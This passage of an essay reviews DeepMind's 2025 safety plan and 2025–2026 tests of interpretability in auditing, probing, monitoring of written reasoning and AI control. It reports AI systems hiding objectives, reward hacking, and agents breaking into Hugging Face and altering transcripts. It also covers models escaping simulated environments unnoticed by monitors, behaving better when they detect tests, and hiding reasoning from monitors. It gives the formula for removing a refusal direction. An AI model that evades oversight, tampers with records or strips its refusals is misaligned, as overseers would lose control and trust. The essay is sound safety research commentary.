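claims at the bottom, but the judge follows only one path of five steps. This works only if it is easier to expose a lie than to get away with one. A dishonest debater might break an argument into so many hard steps that the opponent can't find the false one.

Once overseers can tell good outputs from bad ones, developers use those judgements to train the model. They also look for unusual situations in which the model might still behave badly, and train it on those. Some of these situations are too hard to construct. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains the factors of a very large number, which its developers can't calculate. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers could instead alter the model's activations so that it behaves as if its input contained the factors, then train it to behave well in that state.

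The second line of defence assumes this training has failed, so developers treat the model like an employee who may be working against them. They give it access only to what it needs, run it in a closed environment, keep logs and monitor its actions. A monitor that finds a suspicious action can replace the action with a safer one or send it to a person to investigate.

### Interpretability beside uncertainty and design

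Shah and colleagues call interpretability "a key enabler" of many approaches to safety, because a system is easier to control if people understand it. The other enablers are uncertainty estimation and safer design patterns. All three strengthen the main defences without being part of them. Uncertainty estimates can help a monitor pass difficult cases to a better monitor. Safer design patterns, such as having an agent ask for approval before an expensive purchase, make a system easier to keep safe but often reduce its performance somewhat.

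Readable written reasoning is one of these design patterns. Shah and colleagues seem to separate it from interpretability because developers decide whether to build a model that reasons in text, whereas interpretability researchers usually study whatever model the developers have built. A model that reasons in text might perform worse than one that reasons in a form nobody could read. Shah and colleagues consider written reasoning useful for oversight even when it is not fully faithful. They cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read agents' reasoning caught far more cheating than one that saw only their actions.

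Transparency in the broad sense is therefore divided between at least two enablers, and among three if calibrated confidence counts as transparency, as it does in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues. The announcement by Dragan and colleagues groups some of it under one heading, "Enabling transparency", which covers both interpretability and the design of systems that are easier to understand.

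DeepMind's example of such a design is a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If training rewards it for passing its own tests, it may learn to write easy ones. MONA trains the two steps separately, and an overseer rewards the tests for looking useful. The agent then has no incentive to adopt a long-term plan unless the overseer can see its merits. The full paper, which appeared within a month of that description, lists MONA among methods for limiting how hard a system optimises, not as a transparency method.

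Interpretability seems to be only an enabler because developers could carry out every step of the plan without it, although they would probably do it less well. The plan cannot work without a way to tell good outputs from bad ones, which amplified oversight is meant to provide. Interpretability's immaturity is a weaker explanation, because debate was also unproven and is still part of a main defence. In one experiment that Shah and colleagues cite, debates between skilled people helped judges, but debates between GPT-4 models did not.

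Interpretability has a role in addressing both misuse and misalignment. The chapter on misalignment contains the main discussion, but the chapter on misuse proposes probes to detect users seeking dangerous help. Probes require little extra computation because they use what the model has already computed while processing the text.

### Six uses and the confidence each needs

Shah and colleagues describe six ways to use interpretability against misalignment. An important difference between them is how confident people must be in the interpretability tool's results.

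Debugging demands the least from interpretability. Developers who have caught a model misbehaving want to know why, so that they can correct the cause. They can use an interpretability tool to find possible explanations, then test those in other ways. A wrong explanation wastes some of their time, but it doesn't lead them to release a dangerous model.

Shah and colleagues cite a red-teaming study by Ziegler and colleagues in which, with influential words highlighted, testers needed 35% less time to find inputs that made a model fail. The testers don't have to trust the highlighting, because they can run the model on each input to check. They would need much more confidence to claim that no such input exists, a claim Shah and colleagues would count as an alignment evaluation.

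Monitoring can use both good and mediocre tools. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A cheap probe catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it sends about 10,000 actions to a slower monitor. If that monitor recognises 90% of the harmful actions it receives, together they catch

$$0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.855,$$

or about 86 of the 100. (All these figures are invented.) About 99% of the probe's warnings are false alarms, but it has reduced the slower monitor's work by 99%. The slower monitor has to be more trustworthy, because nobody may check the actions that it approves.

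Developers could also use interpretability to check whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, and even an unreliable check would help. If researchers could guarantee faithfulness, people could look for deception by reading the reasoning and would largely no longer need to inspect the model's internals for this purpose. But outside simple experiments, researchers rarely know whether a piece of reasoning is faithful, so they have few known cases on which to test their tools.

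Alignment evaluations are meant to determine whether a model is pursuing the wrong goals. Behavioural tests can't settle this, because a misaligned model may behave well in order to pass them. Interpretability might, since honest and deceptive behaviour should come from different processes. A tool that only raises suspicions would be useful as one test among several. But if a company wants to release a model mainly because the tool found nothing wrong, it needs high confidence, and Shah and colleagues thought interpretability was very far from providing it.

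One obstacle is that finding a concept in a model doesn't reveal what the model does with it. An advanced chatbot probably has many concepts about its users' beliefs. It needs some of them to explain things clearly, and could use others to manipulate people. To tell these cases apart, researchers may need to understand the algorithm that uses the concepts.

The sixth use is to help with amplified oversight. A tool could show a judge which of a model's claims it is least sure of, or help one debater argue that the other is lying. Confidence matters less here than the tool's resistance to manipulation. Developers train the model on the judge's decisions, so the model may learn to fool any tool that influences those decisions.

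### Ratings of seven techniques

Shah and colleagues also rate the seven main techniques for confidence, giving five a low rating and two a medium one.

| Technique | What it does | Confidence | Cost at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Tests whether activations contain chosen information | Low | Cheap |
| Dictionary learning, including sparse autoencoders | Breaks activations down into a few features | Low | Expensive |
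| Steering vectors | Changes activations to strengthen or weaken a concept | Low | Cheap |
| Training data attribution | Estimates which training examples most influenced an output | Low | Expensive |
| Automated interpretation | Has a language model explain what a feature responds to | Low | Cheap |
| Component attribution | Measures how parts of a model affect a behaviour | Medium | Cheap |
| Circuit analysis | Looks for the mechanism that produces a behaviour | Medium | Expensive |

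Techniques that test what causes a model's output receive the medium ratings. In activation patching, a form of component attribution, a researcher might run a model on the unfinished sentence "I hated that movie, it was" and then run it again with "loved" in place of "hated". The researcher copies the output of one component from the second run into the first. If the model now completes the first sentence with praise, that component carries information about whether the speaker liked the film, and the information affects the completion. A probe could show only that the information is present.

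Such tests can still mislead, because when a researcher disables one component, another may take over its function, making an important component appear to do nothing. In circuit analysis, researchers look for a small set of components that together reproduce a behaviour, but the circuits they find are often messy and reproduce it only partly.

The two techniques rated medium for confidence are also the narrowest. Their conclusions usually apply to one task, such as completing sentences of a particular form, while dictionary learning can cover everything in a model's training data. No technique in the table combines medium confidence with general conclusions, which is roughly what a release decision would need. Researchers might get very high confidence by working out what a model's weights compute, but they had done this mostly for small models, and Shah and colleagues thought it unlikely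 to scale.

The low-rated techniques are much better suited to debugging and red teaming. Dictionary learning, training data attribution and automated interpretation don't need a researcher to choose a concept in advance, so they can suggest explanations that nobody had thought of. The ratings therefore suggest that interpretability in 2025 was closest to being useful where people could check its conclusions by other means.

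The paper is not entirely consistent about how useful interpretability already is. In the extended abstract, Shah and colleagues describe the research as "still quite nascent" and say that researchers could not yet use it to check for hidden misalignment, test the faithfulness of reasoning or improve oversight. But in the section on guiding a model's behaviour, they call existing methods "more than sufficient" to provide meaningful information. As evidence, they cite a probe that was at least 95% accurate at detecting lies in conversations where the model had an incentive to lie.

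These statements are compatible if they concern different questions. To train and test a lie detector of this kind, researchers need examples in which they know the truth. Overseers will most need help with questions too difficult for people to answer, and Shah and colleagues admit elsewhere in the paper that nobody knows how well such probes will work on those.

Shah and colleagues expect interpretability to be useful in many areas or in none. This is a good argument for funding it as an enabler, since success would improve several defences together. It also means the six uses are not independent chances of success.

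### Safety cases based on understanding

A developer can argue in several ways that a model is safe enough. The simplest argument is that the model cannot cause severe harm. Shah and colleagues considered this adequate for the models of early 2025 but expected it to stop working soon. A second is that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model were misaligned. A third is that training gave the model no incentive to pursue the wrong goals, which is hard to show for situations that did not occur in training.

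The remaining argument would rely on developers understanding a finished model well enough to certify its outputs as safe without testing every possible input. Shah and colleagues wrote that they were "currently far from any such safety case".

One proposal, called enumerative safety, is to list every feature in a model and check that none is dangerous. This would require a complete list and correct descriptions. Sparse autoencoders provide neither, because they don't reconstruct the activations perfectly and some of their features have no clear meaning. Even if researchers correctly described 99.9% of a model's million features, 1,000 descriptions would be wrong, and one of those might be the description of a deceptive feature.

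A more modest version would be to identify a process that occurs inside the model before it deceives someone, and then monitor that process. This could support a strong safety case if researchers had also shown that the model cannot deceive people in any other way, but showing that is most of the difficulty.

Shah and colleagues expect the two simpler arguments to be insufficient for highly capable systems, which is why the understanding-based argument matters. Developers can't argue that such a system is unable to cause harm, and it may find ways around its safeguards. Interpretability is only an enabler in the current plan, but it could become a main reason for trusting these systems if it improved enough. Better behavioural tests or mathematical proofs might also provide such a reason.

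### The conflict between training and assurance

The six uses conflict with one another. Olah and his co-authors had warned in 2018 that training a model against an interpretability tool could make the tool unreliable for auditing. Shah and colleagues turned this into a general rule that developers should use different techniques for training and for assurance.

Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new model is misaligned. They have a tool that always clears an aligned model and wrongly clears a misaligned one 20% of the time. If they kept the tool out of training and it now clears the model, the probability of misalignment falls to

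$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.022,$$

or about 2%. But if training has taught misaligned models to get past the tool, it will clear every model, and the probability stays at 10%. The developers see the same clean result in both cases.

This makes interpretability awkward to use for amplified oversight, because using it to improve feedback during training may make it less reliable as a check before release. Developers face the same problem when they use interpretability to train a model to reason more faithfully.

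Monitoring conflicts less with assurance. Developers can use the same tool to check a model before release and to monitor it afterwards, because neither use trains the model. They could still weaken the tool by accident, for instance by choosing whichever version of a model triggers the fewest warnings. Shah and colleagues expect this effect to be minor and advise developers to let monitors use any helpful information, including a model's internals.

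Keeping a tool out of training is a sensible precaution, but it helps only if training against other tools does not make that tool unreliable too. Two probes for deception that use the same activations may well fail together, even if developers trained against only one of them. Developers therefore need tools that fail in different ways, which is difficult because few techniques are trustworthy.

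### Reducing misalignment and increasing misuse

A measure against one of the four risks can also worsen another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many techniques for aligning AI probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Nobody can carry out a long and complicated plan with an AI system that ignores instructions or pursues its own goals. Techniques that make the system controllable remove this obstacle for criminals and dictators as well as everyone else.

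They don't think the conflict is unavoidable. Whether alignment leads to misuse depends partly on whose goals the system serves. A small group can use a system that serves only its goals against everybody else, but if the system serves the interests of everyone who matters morally, there is nobody left outside the group to harm. Alignment can also be partial, so a system might be safe enough not to seize power but not obedient enough to help a dictator do so. It could also be obedient enough to help with a single terrible act but still dangerous in its own right, which is the worst combination.

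In practice, however, people can reuse alignment techniques for their own purposes. One example from Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung is representation engineering, which builds on probing. Researchers find the pattern of activations that corresponds to a property such as honesty, and then strengthen it. Anyone with the same access to the model can weaken it instead. At present, the people with that access are mostly the developer, people who steal the weights, and users of models whose weights are public.

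Shah and colleagues mention a finding that shows how this can happen. Arditi and colleagues discovered that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. If $r$ is that direction, as a vector of length one, an attacker can remove it from the activations $h$ by replacing them with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r.$$

The model then answers requests it would have refused. Other researchers used the same discovery to find a more efficient way to harden models against attack. Interpretability helped both attackers and defenders, and which group gained more probably depends on who can access the weights.

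This supports the argument of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung for models with public weights. The argument is weaker for a model available only through a company's website, because users can't edit its activations, while the company can use probes to detect misuse. A model that is aligned in DeepMind's sense also follows its developer's intentions, so it should refuse a user who wants help with a weapon. That protection depends on the developer having good intentions, and the four risk areas don't clearly cover a developer with bad ones.

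Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that their conclusion is speculative, since they examine only a few techniques and nobody can test AGI yet. They suggest putting more effort into measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other. They think control methods and making models resistant to manipulation could help, but they particularly emphasize governance. Slowing a competitive race between companies or states, for example, should reduce both risks.

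### The scheme since 2025

Google DeepMind had not replaced the four areas by July 2026. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the 2025 paper as still the best place to read their safety team's overall vision. The company had meanwhile added detail to parts of the plan by publishing a roadmap for AI control, which covers the second line of defence, and revising its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. One revision added harmful manipulation as a separate area of risk, and another introduced lighter requirements for less severe dangers.

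The team's priorities changed more than its categories. When it published its previous summary in 2024, its interpretability research focused on sparse autoencoders. After largely disappointing results, it moved most of that effort elsewhere, and it now judges interpretability by whether it helps with practical problems. The team also helped deploy probes against misuse of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

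Written reasoning became more important, although in 2025 Shah and colleagues had listed unfaithfulness as one of its main weaknesses. Shah and Farquhar reply that models mostly write unfaithful reasoning on easy tasks, which they can solve without writing anything down. On a hard enough task, a model has to work through the steps in its text, so the text must contain useful information. People may still be unable to understand that text, and the argument would no longer apply to a model that could do the same work internally.

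Shah and Farquhar therefore want developers to preserve readable reasoning for as long as possible, and they see preparing for its loss as a key goal of interpretability research. But they expect to rely next on AI control if models stop reasoning in readable text, which would leave interpretability in the supporting role it had in 2025.

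## 2025 to 2026: tests of interpretability in its six proposed uses

An enabler has to make something else work better. To find out whether interpretability does, researchers can give some investigators a tool and others nothing, then compare how often they succeed:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{tool}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{no tool}).$$

Shah and colleagues proposed six uses for interpretability in 2025, and researchers have since tested most of them, at least roughly. The results are much better for some uses than for others. Even if an interpretability tool improves performance by 5 percentage points, a developer has little reason to use it if a cheaper method that doesn't look inside the model improves performance by 20.

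### Audits of models with planted secrets

Alignment evaluations need the most confidence, because a company may release a model based on them. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which tried Olah's auditing game on a language model. They trained the model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. One supposed error was that reward models favoured recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find it.

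The result seems to favour looking inside the model, but it doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed. The three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the data included documents about the reward models' errors. The same people couldn't play the game again because they already knew the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. They built 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. These behaviours included flattering every user and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

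| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Control over the first words of each reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated behavioural test | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

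The three best tools don't need access to the model's internals, but five others do. Those five raised the agent's success on some models and lowered it on others. Sheshadri and colleagues taught half of the models their behaviour through documents describing it and the other half through example conversations. They also trained some models more effectively than others not to confess. On the models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

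The agent caused some of the failures. One model cheated at programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder gave the agent a good clue by picking out features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a better investigator might have followed up the clue.

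*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports similarly uneven results on 163 medical models with planted biases. Its auditing agent had 15 turns per investigation, and each use of an interpretability tool took two. All three available tools helped the agent find racial bias, but steering the activations made it do worse on models biased about age.

Anthropic also used these methods on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. Its researchers looked for patterns in the model's activations that represented being in a test. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the tests. This would be hard to learn by prompting alone, and I think it is the most useful thing interpretability has done for alignment evaluations.

 

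Unlike the auditing games, though, this analysis had no known right answer, so it could not show what the researchers had missed.

### Debugging and red teaming

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and readable part of the model, whereas a fault that arises on its own may be more diffuse. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted.

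Their pipeline, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 answers to each. A second model picks out something odd in the answers and edits the prompt in various ways to see what makes the oddity go away. In one case, Google's Gemma model misread a short piece of code. In 26 of 30 answers, it said that a function returned random numbers from 2 to 9, when the range was 2 to 11. When the investigating model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 answers, which showed that the original names had misled it.

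Each edit yields a question with a known answer. If $r$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing the behaviour when

$$|r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}| \ge 0.5,$$

and as leaving it alone when the difference is at most 0.15. Renaming the parameters changed the rate by 25/30, or about 0.83.

They then asked an AI agent to predict whether particular edits would matter. One version of the agent saw only the transcript. Others could also consult a tool up to five times. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, an "activation oracle" that answers questions about a model's activations, and a natural-language autoencoder that describes activations in words. All three had helped in earlier auditing games, but here none improved the agent's predictions. The result was the same with predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and after another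 model had searched overnight for better prompts and settings for the tools.

The experiment comes close to testing Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 hope that transparency tools should let people predict a model's behaviour without running it. The tools usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but hardly ever the connection between them. Among the edits that did matter, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. Shah and colleagues had warned a year earlier that finding a concept in a model doesn't reveal what the model does with it.

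Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations. They excluded steering and activation patching because a predictor that can intervene in a model could more or less run the experiment instead of predicting its result. The study therefore provides little evidence about these two methods, which are the best suited to finding causes. A developer debugging a model has no reason to accept the restriction. CHIVE itself, which works by editing prompts, is a good debugging method and costs one or two dollars per investigation.

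The best recent result for interpretability in debugging comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company that used the training data and methods the research institute Ai2 publishes for its models. According to Ai2's September 2026 description, Goodfire predicted how a round of training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and tested targeted fixes that kept the broader gains from training. This is useful for debugging because developers can check a suspected example by changing it and training again. But Ai2 promotes open models and Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so both had an interest in a good result.

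The largest debugging job of 2026 seems to have involved no interpretability. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. According to Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, they had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. The agents had looked for ways to alter the transcripts, and METR judged that about 7% of those it evaluated contained successful alterations, all of them small.

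In red teaming, a tool only has to suggest where to look. One set of AuditBench models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in one of 16 investigations of a particular model. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in eight. An activation oracle raised this to 14. But two of the prompting tools scored 15, so even here the model's internals were not the best source of ideas. Tools could also mislead the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these up.

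### Probes as monitors

Interpretability has done best at monitoring, though with its simplest tool, the ordinary probe. In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which compared ordinary probes with probes that used the features of a sparse autoencoder. The task was to recognise users who wanted help with something harmful. On unfamiliar prompts, the ordinary probes did very well and the autoencoder versions did distinctly worse. Researchers had hoped that the autoencoder's features would work better on such prompts, because they were supposed to correspond to real concepts. The comparison produced one of the disappointing results that led the team to turn away from sparse autoencoders.

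*Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (January 2026), by János Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind, found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones, which is one reason a probe that works in an experiment may fail in a product. The team designed probes that handled length better, but also needed varied training data to make them reliable in other conditions. Pairing a probe with a language model that checked the doubtful cases gave the best results for its cost. This setup resembles the two-stage monitor that Shah and colleagues had recommended. The work informed the probes that DeepMind put into Gemini.

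Those probes look for misuse by users. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for the model's own misbehaviour. Its researchers studied three capable models with public weights, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on tasks that involve long series of actions. To find a signal for reward hacking, they wrote simple examples of code and compared the average activations for the two kinds of behaviour. If these averages are $\mu_{\text{hack}}$ and $\mu_{\text{honest}}$, the signal for new activations $h$ is

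$$s = (\mu_{\text{hack}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}) \cdot h.$$

To check what this direction represented, they searched ordinary internet text for passages that activated it strongly. They found some about computers built to do well on speed tests and about a program that hid information to cheat. Probes for the signal caught cases of reward hacking that a language model reading the chain of thought had missed, and they worked on data unlike their training examples.

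This result is more impressive than most because the probes added something to an alternative that developers already use. They also need little enough compute to run all the time. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, but those figures may overstate the problem, because its examples include models that merely recognise an evaluation or reason about hidden tests, as well as models that copy a memorised solution. A probe for such a broad category may often fire when nothing bad is happening. The results on these three models also do not show that the same probes would work on a model that had learned to avoid them.

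### Written reasoning under strain

Checking whether a model's written reasoning is faithful matters more because developers rely heavily on that text for oversight. OpenAI wrote that its chain-of-thought monitor, had it been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had described such monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* as an imperfect but unique opportunity, and warned that developers could lose it through the way they built their models.

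Two abilities threaten the monitoring of a model's written reasoning. A model may leave the important steps out of its text if it can solve hard problems without writing anything down. It can also leave out whatever would alarm a reader if it can control what it writes. This second ability seemed weak as recently as March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading models were poor at shaping their reasoning on request.

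By November OpenAI was less reassuring. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied how each stage of development affects the two abilities. They found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling its reasoning. The ability to do without written reasoning depends more on the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure success at this by perplexity,

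$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Bigr),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the words or word fragments of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations. Lower perplexity went with a greater ability to reason without writing, and so did some changes to the model's architecture.

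This is awkward because developers want lower perplexity from the first stage of training. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all the leading companies to publish their own figures. Wang and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but they still expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

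The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found signs of this in models it tested before release. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might erode. In December 2026 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

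*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The figure for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. These tests measure what models can do when instructed, and AISI gave no figure for how often they do it unprompted.

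The first result bears on Shah and Farquhar's July defense of written reasoning, which was that a model has to write down its steps when a task is hard enough. That may still be true, but the task now has to be considerably harder. A model may no longer write down any steps for a plan that takes a person half an hour to think through.

AISI also asked models to escape from simulated closed environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without setting off an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. The tested version had its safeguards switched off. It also refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% leaves out, so it escaped unnoticed in about

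$$(1 - 0.64) \times 0.45 \approx 0.16$$

of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. AISI concluded that monitoring is still useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

Models' awareness of being watched complicates all these measurements. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor.

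Interpretability could in principle show whether a model's written reasoning still reflects what the model is doing. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three reasoning models with public weights. In tasks about security flaws in code, probes detected relevant information in the activations, and removing it changed what the models did. Yet a monitor did no better than always guessing the more common answer, even when it had the correct answer to refer to. In factual questions that included a hint from an authority, a monitor could tell whether the hint had changed the model's answer, but seven kinds of internal analysis found no compact mechanism responsible. Researchers therefore need to test the monitor separately from studying the model's internals, because success at one doesn't guarantee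 success at the other.

There may be a way to slow the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought $C$ for being informative about the model's answer $Y$, in the sense of

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer and $H(Y \mid C)$ is what remains after reading the reasoning. Because no monitor takes part, the model isn't learning to fool one. The method improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning other training had made harder to monitor, and gave some benefit in models without that problem. It has an obvious gap, though. A chain of thought can predict an answer perfectly without revealing why the model chose it.

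AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical monitor as an AI agent that reviews another agent's actions and reasoning text. If the text becomes uninformative, the monitor can use only the actions. Shah and Farquhar want to use interpretability to prepare for that loss. Of interpretability's proposed tasks, this is the one where success is most urgently needed and progress is least advanced.

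### Amplified oversight

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an interpretability tool helps a judge decide a debate between AI systems or catch a dishonest debater. The nearest substitute is the CHIVE experiment, in which one model judged claims about another. The interpretability tools changed the judging model's answers, sometimes for the better, but they misled it or left out the relevant information often enough to cancel the benefit.

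A tool that helps only some of the time could still be useful to a judge who knows when to trust it. However, amplified oversight is a harder setting than CHIVE because the model under examination may be learning from the judge's decisions, which could give it a reason to interfere. A tool that doesn't help even when the model has no such reason is unlikely to help in amplified oversight.

### Amodei, Nanda and Hendrycks

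People who know this research well have drawn very different conclusions from it. In April 2025, the same month as DeepMind's plan, Dario Amodei published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Nine years earlier, Amodei's list of concrete problems had left transparency out. Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, now attributed many of the risks of AI to people's lack of understanding of how the systems work. Amodei hoped that researchers would eventually have something like a brain scan that could reveal a model's tendency to deceive or seek power, along with weaknesses nobody had thought to test for. Developers would scan a model, fix the problems they found, and scan it again.

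Amodei described a race between interpretability and model capability. He thought models as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, while a reliable scan might take five to ten years. Anthropic's goal by 2027 was interpretability that could reliably detect most problems in models, and Amodei urged other companies and academics to join the effort.

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, replied to hopes of this kind in May with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda thought that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing would provide high confidence that a very capable system was safe. Interpretability tools make errors that researchers struggle to measure, and failing to find deception doesn't show that there is none, because a model may represent it in a form the tools can't see. But Nanda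 still thought the research worth doing, as one layer of defence among several. If an interpretability tool misses half of all deceptive models and a behavioural test misses a fifth, using both would let through

$$0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1,$$

or a tenth, provided that their errors are independent. A tool that is hopeless as a guarantee can still halve the number of failures.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda's team proposed choosing problems that matter for safety, starting with the simplest method that might work, and measuring progress by results on tasks rather than by how much of a network people understood. Henry quotes the team's admission that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents that reason at length in complicated environments.

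Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, also from May 2025, arguing that researchers were looking for the wrong kind of explanation. They argued that large neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, and that the behavior of such systems can rarely be explained by a short account of how their parts interact. Meteorologists, for example, forecast rain without tracking individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott saw few results from more than a decade of work and substantial funding. They preferred to work from the top down, by finding and adjusting the patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty. This criticism is stronger than Hendrycks's low rating for tractability in 2022, which left open the possibility that the field only needed better ideas.

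Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published in the same month as the pragmatic plan. Gao argued that researchers were making steady progress towards simpler and more faithful accounts of how networks work, including by training networks with far fewer connections. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had coined the term "microscope AI" and now works at Goodfire, argued in an essay that neural networks may be more readable than people think. Other researchers responded with both praise and scepticism. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

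Henry instead defends interpretability by arguing that testing fails when a model behaves differently under observation, whereas reading its computations doesn't obviously fail for that reason. This argument is right, and the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an example, but it doesn't answer Nanda's worry about what someone reading the computations will overlook.

So far the experiments fit Nanda's position best. Simple probes are useful, more ambitious tools sometimes help, and no tool comes close to certifying a model. Amodei's target date has not passed, and Anthropic may have better tools than the ones researchers tested on small public models. But of the four researchers who found no uplift in August 2026, three work at Anthropic and the fourth is in its fellowship programme, so their result does not suggest that a reliable scan is close.

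The evidence for Hendrycks's view is mixed. Probes, a top-down method, have been better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. But steering a model towards honesty is also a top-down method, and it had the worst result of all the internal tools in AuditBench, so working from the top down evidently doesn't keep researchers from misleading themselves.

### Goodfire and Transluce at OpenAI

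In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company and take on part of its scrutiny. OpenAI would not pay everyone doing this work. The tasks given to Goodfire and Transluce are quite different from bringing interpretability into assurance, even though Goodfire specialises in interpretability and Transluce develops tools for understanding AI behaviour.

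Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to analyse models' internals. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, which gives the main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

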